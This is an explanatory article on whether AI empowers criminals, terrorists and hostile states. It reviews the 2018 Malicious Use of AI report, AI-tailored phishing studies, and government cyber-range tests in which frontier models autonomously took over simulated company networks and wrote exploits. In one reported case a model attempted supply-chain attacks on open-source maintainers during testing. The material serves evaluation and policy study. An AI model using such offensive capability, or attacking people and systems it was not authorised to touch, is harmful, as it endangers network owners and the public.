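# Could AI empower criminals, terrorists and rogue states? The warning attributed to Cambridge's CSER in June 2026

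## What is the June 2026 Cambridge warning, and what can be confirmed?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster misuses AI by cloning a stranger's voice to ask that stranger's parents for money, and a spy agency misuses it by having a chatbot write code for breaking into a ministry's computers. Security researchers have warned about such uses since at least 2018. They disagree mostly about how much harm AI adds to what criminals, terrorists and hostile states could already do, and how much of that harm anyone can prevent.

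In outline, the warning attributed to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in June 2026 is that AI could strengthen criminals, terrorists and hostile states through cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, and biological and chemical threats, and that stronger safety measures are needed. Searches in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish found no published report that fits this description and no press coverage of one. CSER may have published one quietly, and an entry in the centre's own list of publications would confirm this. The warning has no known title, authors, method or data, so it is best treated as a hypothesis from a plausible source, and the evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere.

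### The centre

The attribution to CSER is plausible because the warning's subject is close to the centre's work. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an introduction for donors, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the survival of the entire human species. CSER describes its field as "existential and global catastrophic risks", which also covers disasters that leave survivors. Its subjects include nuclear war, climate change, engineered biology and AI, and its staff include physicists and political scientists.

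Much of this work is directed at people in government. CSER researchers have worked inside government agencies to pass on findings about arms control and online regulation, and the centre has taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. S. M. Amadae, its director, told Physics Today that the exercises showed how easily such leaders could be persuaded to buy more kinds of weapons. Since 2025 CSER has taught a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, with about 30 students in the first class.

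The biological part of the warning would be consistent with what the founders say in public. Rees told the magazine that an engineered pandemic is among his worst fears, because others can detect the building of a nuclear weapon, whereas a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. Fraud fits less well, because it doesn't threaten human survival, and a centre for existential risk would need some reason to cover it. One possible reason is that petty thieves and would-be mass murderers can use the same general-purpose systems, so anyone studying the second group has to look at the first.

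The Physics Today article appeared on 25 June 2026, the same month as the supposed report. Its author interviewed both Rees and Amadae and touched on AI misuse, but mentioned no new CSER publication about it. This is only slight evidence against the existence of a major report, because the article is mainly about how such centres work and train students, and magazine interviews often take place weeks before they are published.

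### Two possible sources of confusion

Two other documents could have given rise to the attribution, though nothing shows that either did.

The older one is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report in which 26 authors from CSER, OpenAI and other organisations forecast threats to digital, physical and political security. The University of Cambridge announced it on a web page, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which describes a warning about misuse by "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists". The 2026 warning lists the same groups in almost the same words. The page is undated, so someone who finds it through a search engine could mistake it for news. A blog post from CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, credited the report to CSER in its headline, *CSER releases ground-breaking report on dangers of AI*, although CSER was one of several institutions behind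 it. Newspapers also picked up the phrase. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Malicious Use of AI Could Pose Security Risks*, for example, refers to "rogue states, criminals and lone-wolf attackers".

The university's page and the 2026 warning differ on weapons. The page focuses on drones and hijacked vehicles, which are absent from the warning, and does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which are prominent in it. Someone simply recirculating the old announcement would therefore not explain the whole warning, because the material on biological and chemical weapons would have had to be added.

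The newer candidate dates from June 2026, but it comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, rather than Cambridge, England. On 3 June, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a survey of 272 AI experts. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), came from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the institute, and the University of Queensland in Australia. Two days later, the University of Queensland published its own announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which opens by calling AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology.

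The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgement in rounds. Panel members answer the same questions separately, then see a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own in the next round. Anonymity is meant to keep famous or outspoken members from swaying the group. This panel went through three rounds in late 2025. Its members came from 37 countries and from industry, universities, government and civil society. They assessed 24 categories of risk over the next five years under two scenarios, which MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes. In "business as usual", current trends continue without further intervention. In "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments adopt reasonable measures that are worth their cost.

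Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of more than 10% of leading to a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above that line. The risks from which they expected the most severe harm were:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks
- competitive dynamics, meaning the pressure on developers and states to outrun one another
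- the centralisation of power
- sophisticated false information

The warning attributed to CSER includes weapons, cyberattacks and false information, and MIT Sloan gives the design of bioweapons as an example of the misuse the panel had in mind. Competition and the centralisation of power are a separate issue, since they can do damage without any criminal or terrorist taking part. Fraud is not listed separately in the top five, though the panel ranked finance among the most vulnerable sectors.

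The survey counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 cost more than $100 billion, so an expensive enough wave of computer crime could meet the definition without killing anyone. An expert who put the risk from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10% was therefore not necessarily predicting mass death.

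Readers also cannot combine the risks into one overall probability. The researchers rule this out because the categories overlap and the scenarios interact. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But a single attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", and this calculation would treat it as two separate dangers.

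The survey's panel consisted of people who specialise in assessing AI risk, and people who choose to study a danger probably rate it higher than others do. Repeated rounds can bring a panel's answers closer together without giving it any new facts. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compared the results with nuclear power and aviation, where "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable". Engineers in those industries can draw on decades of recorded failures, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will happen.

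The survey's findings on remedies are close to the warning's call for stronger safety measures. The experts placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on regulators, governments and standards bodies, and expected users and the public to suffer most of the harm. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, argued that competition gives laboratories and governments too little reason to slow down or to spend enough on safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. The drop from 18 risks to five also reflects what the panel thinks such measures could achieve, although the experts were judging hypothetical measures, not the results of real ones.

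Two other events that summer could have added to the confusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks issued on 22 June by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 10 July the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, a different body from CSER, published a study of AI use by the jihadist group Boko Haram. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* introduces the study as research from the University of Cambridge.

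### Misuse, uplift and the other basic terms

Judging whether the warning is right, whoever wrote it, requires distinguishing misuse from accidents and loss of control, which are easily confused. Misuse covers only intended harm. If a company tells an AI system to tidy its customer records and the system deletes them, that is an accident. If a system evades its operators in pursuit of a goal they never gave it, that is a loss of control, and the operators are among its victims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks, the wider effects of AI on society, such as disruption of the labour market.

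That report is the broadest official survey of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might go wrong. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Anyone who cites it in favour of a particular law is therefore drawing their own conclusion.

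A threat actor is a person, group or state that carries out or plans attacks. The term is deliberately broad, covering both a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool and a military intelligence service, though the two stand to gain very different things from AI.

The gain to each of them is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the other tools and information available to them. Suppose a tenant in Lisbon who speaks no Portuguese wants to complain to her landlord about a broken boiler. With a dictionary and a free translation website, she could write an understandable letter in an hour. With a chatbot, she could write a fluent one in five minutes. Her uplift is the better letter and the 55 minutes saved, compared with using the dictionary and website. Her neighbour, who grew up in Lisbon and writes such letters easily, gets hardly any uplift from the same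 chatbot.

For a task that either succeeds or fails, one can write this as a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with AI and all other available tools) − P(success with all other available tools)

People who are alarmed by a chatbot's answer often forget the second probability. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a public encyclopaedia provides almost no uplift. It is also a mistake to dismiss a small difference. If a novice's chance of carrying out some attack rises from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the uplift is only two percentage points, but a thousand such novices would then succeed about 30 times instead of 10. The formula also leaves out time and money, which can matter more than the odds of any single attempt when an attacker can fail without consequence and try again.

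A warning about uplift assumes little about the future of AI, and does not depend on machines outthinking humanity. Daniel Holz, a physicist who founded a centre similar to CSER at the University of Chicago, told Physics Today that the danger is generally "AI plus something else", such as cyberattacks or disinformation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a school of thought that regards AI as a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and lists among that school's main concerns "the expansion of capability to a wider set of actors", which is very nearly the warning attributed to CSER.

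How far capability spreads depends partly on the kind of model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers use safeguards to make such models harder to misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and limit who gets access. Filters, monitoring and access limits work best while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

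A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up that control. It publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A user can then leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot see this happen or take the copy back. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model closely and small firms build on it without asking permission, and these benefits would be lost if every model were closed.

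Finally, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, distinguishes agents from standalone chatbots by their ability to plan, split a job into parts, keep track of context and coordinate other agents working under them. A chatbot can draft a deceptive email for a thief, who must still find the victim, send the message and deal with the reply. An agent can do all of that itself and repeat it a thousand times, so a thief may gain the labour of a large staff even without learning anything new.

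## What did Cambridge researchers and others forecast in 2018?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published on 21 February 2018, was the first broad statement of this warning. It built on a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford a year earlier. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the workshop. Four of the paper's 26 authors worked at CSER, and the others came from Oxford, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and elsewhere. Two of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

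The authors considered only the misuse of AI that already existed in laboratories or could plausibly exist within five years. They left out mass unemployment and races between developers. They hardly mentioned biological and chemical weapons, and discussed biotechnology mostly as a field with useful rules about publishing dangerous research.

### Reaching many victims or tailoring each attack

The central argument is economic and is easiest to see in phishing, which means tricking people into handing over money or information with a message that looks trustworthy. A thief can send one message to a million strangers for almost nothing, but hardly anyone will fall for it. Spear phishing, in which the thief might spend a day studying one accountant and then write an email that seems to come from her boss, works far more often, but nobody can do it by hand to a million people.

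Brundage and colleagues took this trade-off from a 2010 paper by the security researcher Cormac Herley, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Herley wanted to explain why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions. Attacks that take effort for each victim are profitable only if the victim is worth much more than average, so a sensible attacker ignores nearly everyone, which keeps most careless users safe.

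A message is worth sending if *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it works, *v* is what the thief gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of preparing and sending it. The gain must therefore exceed *c*/*p*. The numbers in this table are invented and assume 100,000 people who each have $200 to steal.

| Method | Cost per message | Share fooled | Smallest gain worth chasing | Profit from all 100,000 |
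|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical messages | $0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $1,990 |
| Tailored by hand | $30 | 1 in 10 | $300 | −$1,000,000 |
| Tailored by software | $0.03 | 1 in 20 | $0.60 | $997,000 |

A thief who writes by hand would leave all these people alone, because $200 is less than $300. The software fools only half as many people as the human writer, but the attack is still very profitable because each message costs a thousandth as much. Real thieves would make much less than this, because email providers block large campaigns and somebody has to move the stolen money.

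In 2018 there was little evidence that software could tailor phishing messages. The best example was a system from the security firm ZeroFox that wrote tweets to match each target's interests. In a much better test, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails tailored by AI, and 24.2% for emails tailored by people. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents a click. If a human writer earned even $5 per email, a click would cost about $21.

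The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Czybik and colleagues put the advantage of AI tailoring over generic emails at 2.74 times, while *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, puts it at 2.4. BIFOLD argues that criminals would do better, because the researchers used simple models and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study. However, a click is only the first step of a theft.

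A smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), found no gap between AI and human experts. Emails from each got clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% for ordinary scam emails. But the 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), estimates that AI makes phishing 50 times more profitable in the most favourable case.

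The 2018 argument requires only that AI tailor messages cheaply and reasonably well, not that it match a skilled con artist, and AI did this in both experiments. Czybik and colleagues also found that people with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often, so a modest online profile may offer little protection once attackers no longer have to choose their targets carefully.

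### How threats change, and where

Brundage and colleagues generalised from phishing to other attacks. They called an AI system efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. They concluded that existing threats would expand because of these properties and because software spreads easily. More people could carry out a given attack, those who already could would do so more often, and attackers would target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

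They thought willingness to attack might grow too. Someone who never sees the victim, and expects nobody to trace the attack, has fewer reasons to hold back. Their evidence was that military drone pilots, who kill from a great distance but still watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. If attackers didn't have to watch, they might be spared some of that burden. This is plausible, but the psychology of soldiers is weak evidence about terrorists, many of whom seem untroubled by seeing their victims.

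AI would also make new attacks possible, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly, which few people can do, or steering every drone in a large swarm, which no team of humans could do. Attackers could exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that ordinary people and companies rely on. Changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign can make a vision system read it as something else, though a person would notice nothing. A thousand cars running the same software would all make the same mistake.

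Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides the threats into digital, physical and political security, and illustrates each with a short story. In the digital story, a woman who manages a building's security robot opens a model train brochure that contains malicious code. An AI system had chosen the topic because her online profile showed that she liked model trains. In the physical story, a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. In the political story, an angry citizen orders smoke bombs for a protest, and the police visit him because a prediction system has flagged him. Here the man's own government is misusing AI, a case that the 2026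 warning about criminals, terrorists and hostile states seems to leave out.

### What the authors recommended

The 2018 report made four modest recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should accept that their work can be used for harm, let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security, where "red teams" of friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists and national security experts.

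It would be hard to object to these recommendations, or to tell whether anyone had followed them. The research agenda that followed was more specific. It included whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, and whether companies could let customers use a model without giving them the model itself. Most frontier developers now sell access this way, though they also have commercial reasons to do so. *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, a follow-up by Belfield, one of the CSER authors, mentions an early case of withholding, when OpenAI held back the full details of its text generator GPT-2 out of concern about synthetic media. Belfield does not claim that the 2018 work caused that decision.

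### Scoring the forecasts

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, looked five years ahead. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, spoke of "the next five to ten years". The five-year period ended in February 2023, and the ten-year period ends in February 2028. The paper cautioned that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. It would therefore be unfair to judge each scenario as a prediction, but the kinds of attack it described can be compared with what has happened since.

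The digital and political forecasts have been the most accurate. Attackers now use machine-written spear phishing, cloned voices, believable fake video and automated discovery of software flaws. Much of this came later than *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested. ChatGPT, which made fluent machine writing widely available, appeared less than three months before the paper's five-year forecast period ended. The paper also correctly predicted that developers would increasingly restrict access to powerful models, and its doubt that such restrictions would fully work was justified.

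Other forecasts are too vague to score, or too hard to check. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that malicious use of AI would grow along with its use in general, but that is true of nearly any popular technology, as the paper acknowledged by comparing AI to electricity. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace, but gave no starting level to measure against. It cited a survey in which 62% of people at Black Hat, a security conference, believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. That forecast is precise but almost impossible to check, because investigators often can't tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system produced an attack. In early 2018 the researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

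### Drones

Journalists focused on the physical attacks. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) mentioned driverless car crashes and weaponised drones in its first sentence.

By 2018, the Islamic State and Hamas had already used armed drones with human pilots. Brundage and colleagues argued that autonomy would make such attacks worse by letting one person launch many drones at once and by removing the need to be nearby. Free software for recognising faces, planning routes and coordinating swarms was already available, and a drone that can deliver a parcel is not very different from one that can deliver a bomb. The researchers expected defence to fall behind for some years because radar, nets and lasers, though affordable for an airport, cost too much to install on every city street.

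The part of this forecast about cheap drones came true quickly. Belfield recalled that British police spent several days in 2018 failing to deal with a drone over Gatwick airport. They never caught a pilot. Venezuela's government said the same year that someone had tried to kill its president with drones. Belfield thought this was most likely propaganda, but still a sign of things to come. In November 2021 a drone carrying explosives hit the Baghdad home of Mustafa al-Kadhimi, then Iraq's prime minister, who survived. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of these incidents.

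Soldiers were the first to make serious use of autonomy in drones, though Brundage and colleagues had worried mainly about small groups and individuals. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a radio link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that the drone had picked its own targets. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides fly huge numbers of cheap drones, mostly with human pilots. Jamming the radio link is one of the cheapest defences, and both armies have responded with software that keeps a drone on course for its target after the pilot loses contact. Brundage and colleagues had correctly identified signal jamming as a reason to want autonomous machines.

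The same software would add little to a terrorist's attack on one unprotected person, because anyone can buy a piloted drone and learn to fly it. It would help more if the target had jammers, or if the attacker wanted to launch 50 drones and didn't have 50 pilots. In both cases the attacker would still need explosives, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted are fairly well controlled in rich countries. No terrorist group is known to have used an autonomous swarm, or a drone that hunts for a particular face, before the 2023 deadline. That is only mild reassurance about the years since, because the war has taught many thousands of people to build and fly armed drones, and the guidance software keeps getting cheaper.

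### Driverless vehicles

The forecast about vehicles has proved less accurate. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" described two ways to cause a deliberate crash. An attacker could fool a car's vision system, as with the altered stop sign, or break into its computers. As an example of the second, it cited researchers who had brought a Jeep to a standstill on a busy highway and later gained control of its steering and acceleration. The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver, so this danger comes from connecting cars to networks and does not depend on AI. The University of Cambridge went further in its announcement, describing attackers crashing whole fleets of autonomous vehicles.

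There had been no deliberate mass crash of driverless cars by 2023, and one would have made news worldwide. The best-known interference with driverless cars that year came from protesters in San Francisco, who found that putting a traffic cone on a robot taxi's bonnet immobilised it. They were exploiting a flaw that human drivers don't have, as "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had predicted attackers would, but the cars stopped rather than crashed.

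The forecast probably failed for two reasons. Few fully driverless cars were on the road, so there was no large fleet to attack. Terrorists can also easily use ordinary vehicles as weapons. The man who killed 86 people in Nice in 2016 drove the lorry himself. Autonomy would let such an attacker stay away from the scene, but many of them expect to die anyway. A hostile state that wanted to disable thousands of cars at once would gain much more from autonomy, and that danger will grow as fleets do. The forecast was wrong about timing, but it is too early to tell whether such attacks will eventually happen.

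### Criticism at the time

One critic, the blogger clarenceomoore (2018), argued in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* that Brundage and colleagues mostly called things "plausible" and left out risk, which security professionals define as probability multiplied by impact. The criticism is fair, because a government choosing between drone defences and better email filters needs to know which attack is likelier and which would do more damage, not just that both are plausible.

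Alan Smeaton, a data scientist at Dublin City University, called the work valuable and timely in Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), but objected that it did not separate what governments can regulate from what they can't. Smeaton thought regulating the uses of AI was impossible because nobody can anticipate them.

The authors do not seem to have answered either critic directly. They had already acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves on many points, and argued that uncertainty did not justify inaction. Belfield's follow-up describes a warm reception, including attention from a House of Lords committee, but gives no probabilities. In late 2025, nearly eight years after the original warning, MIT and Queensland researchers obtained probabilities from an expert panel.

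Forecasters might not have been able to give better numbers in 2018. An article in War on the Rocks argues that attackers and defenders discover the tactics for new kinds of force by trial and error, so nobody can foresee much of the outcome. The effects of having more of something familiar may be easier to predict. The record since 2018 fits this fairly well, since the prediction that phishing would get cheaper was a better forecast than the scenario of an exploding cleaning robot.

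The deepest disagreement was about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Three weeks after the warning appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, argued that AI could favour defenders on the internet. Attackers already had the speed of computers, but defence still depended on people, who are slow and get bored, so defenders had more to gain from automation. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run. They expected defences to succeed where the solution was visible, needed little coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it. This would leave individuals, small firms and poor states exposed. They also thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. Schneier may agree with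 that last point, since he later co-wrote the phishing study with Heiding. It is still unclear which side AI will favour in computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sets out 44 ways in which AI could affect attack and defence, not all of which favour the same side.

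## Does AI make sophisticated cyberattacks cheap?

Phishing gets an attacker into one account or computer. In a sophisticated attack, the attacker then works through a protected network, sometimes using flaws its owner doesn't know about, until they control all of it. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that an AI model had taken over a simulated company's network on its own, at a typical cost of $168. The technical work has clearly become cheap, but the whole crime may not have, because nobody was guarding the simulated company and a real thief would still have to turn the break-in into money.

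### The attack chain

Specialists call the stages of an attack the attack chain. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber services, lists the seven stages below. The order varies, and attackers often repeat a stage.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI can save |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Hours of reading |
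| Initial access | Gets into one account or computer | The labour of tailored phishing, or the skill to use a software flaw |
| Foothold | Makes sure they can come back | Time spent adapting tools |
| Credential access | Obtains passwords and similar secrets | Time spent searching |
| Privilege escalation | Gains an administrator's powers | Rare skill, if no known method works |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other computers | Hours of trial and error |
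| Objective | Takes control of the network | Little, if the earlier stages have worked |

AI saves labour at nearly every stage of an attack, but it reduces the need for the rarest skill at the two stages where an attacker may need an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of someone else's computer. Few people can write one for an up-to-date browser or operating system. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the model worked backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* (Fussell, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which the company's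 model Claude Mythos Preview wrote privilege escalation exploits for Windows for about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge to encourage automated defence. In the 2025 final, the competing systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The 2026 results go well beyond this, because finding a flaw is only the first step in writing an exploit.

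Most criminals may not need new exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that attackers want easy money and can still get it by using flaws that are years old. Sanabria, who writes for people defending networks, had seen no rise in attacks using "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists yet. Cheap exploits would matter more to a spy agency with a well-protected target, or to criminals if companies installed updates much faster.

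### Tests on simulated networks

AISI first tested models on small, separate tasks, such as finding one weakness in one program. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by late 2025. But an attacker has to link dozens of such tasks together and recover when one fails. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must get through without help.

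One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

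A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had left for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no such route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

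| Model | Range | Reported | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
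| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run, the one in the headline, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had needed five months to build the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some journalists compared this with the five hours the model took to break into it, though these are different tasks.

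Both Astra models tested hypotheses about the network and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI, which makes them, rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is very strong for official advice.

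The security company Irregular also found a large improvement when it gave models real software and hardware to attack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI system. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A network can evidently follow much of the standard advice, as Zero Energy does, and still be much easier to break into than the best-protected systems.

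The model is also only part of what an attacker uses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished at first, but cheap supporting software then closed the gap. Ranking models without such software can therefore make the weaker ones look safer than they are.

### Cost per success

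The price of one attempt means little without the chance that it works. The expected cost per success is

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

An attacker who succeeds one time in four pays for four attempts per success, on average. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding and that a failure costs only the computing.

AISI estimates that a full run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. The model completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, but it never took over the network in ten attempts. The expected cost of a takeover is the cost of a run divided by the success rate, which gives no finite figure when no run succeeds. Counting each attempt as half a success would wrongly give $170. Ten failures don't prove that success is impossible, because a model with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about one time in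 20. The results therefore fit any cost from about $330 upwards, including an infinite one.

Average progress is misleading because one failed step can stop the whole attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, the first failure ends the attempt, and every attempt costs $85 however far it gets. If the model completes each step with probability *q*, it completes all of them with probability *q*^32.

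| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of a complete takeover | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | $2,480 |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | $440 |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | $117 |

Between the first row and the last, the average progress roughly triples and the cost falls by about 95%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a model that was useless to a criminal cheap to use, which is roughly what happened in 2026. In a real attack, some steps are harder than others, and models tend to get stuck at particular points. If a model cannot do one step at all, its chance of a takeover is zero, however good it is at the other 31.

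A half-finished attack can still be useful. A thief might find the customer database at step 12 and copy it, or an expert could take over where the model got stuck. In the second case, AI has saved the expert perhaps ten hours, but a novice using the same model has gained nothing.

Cheap attempts can compete with human labour even if few of them succeed. If an expert charges $100 an hour, always succeeds and needs the full 20 hours, a takeover costs $2,000. At $85 each, attempts cost less per takeover if more than about 4% of them succeed.

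GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its cost per success is about the median cost of a run, $168. A few long runs could make the average higher. A true success rate of 78% could also have produced 12 successes in 12 runs, but the cost per success would then be only about $215.

### What the tests leave out

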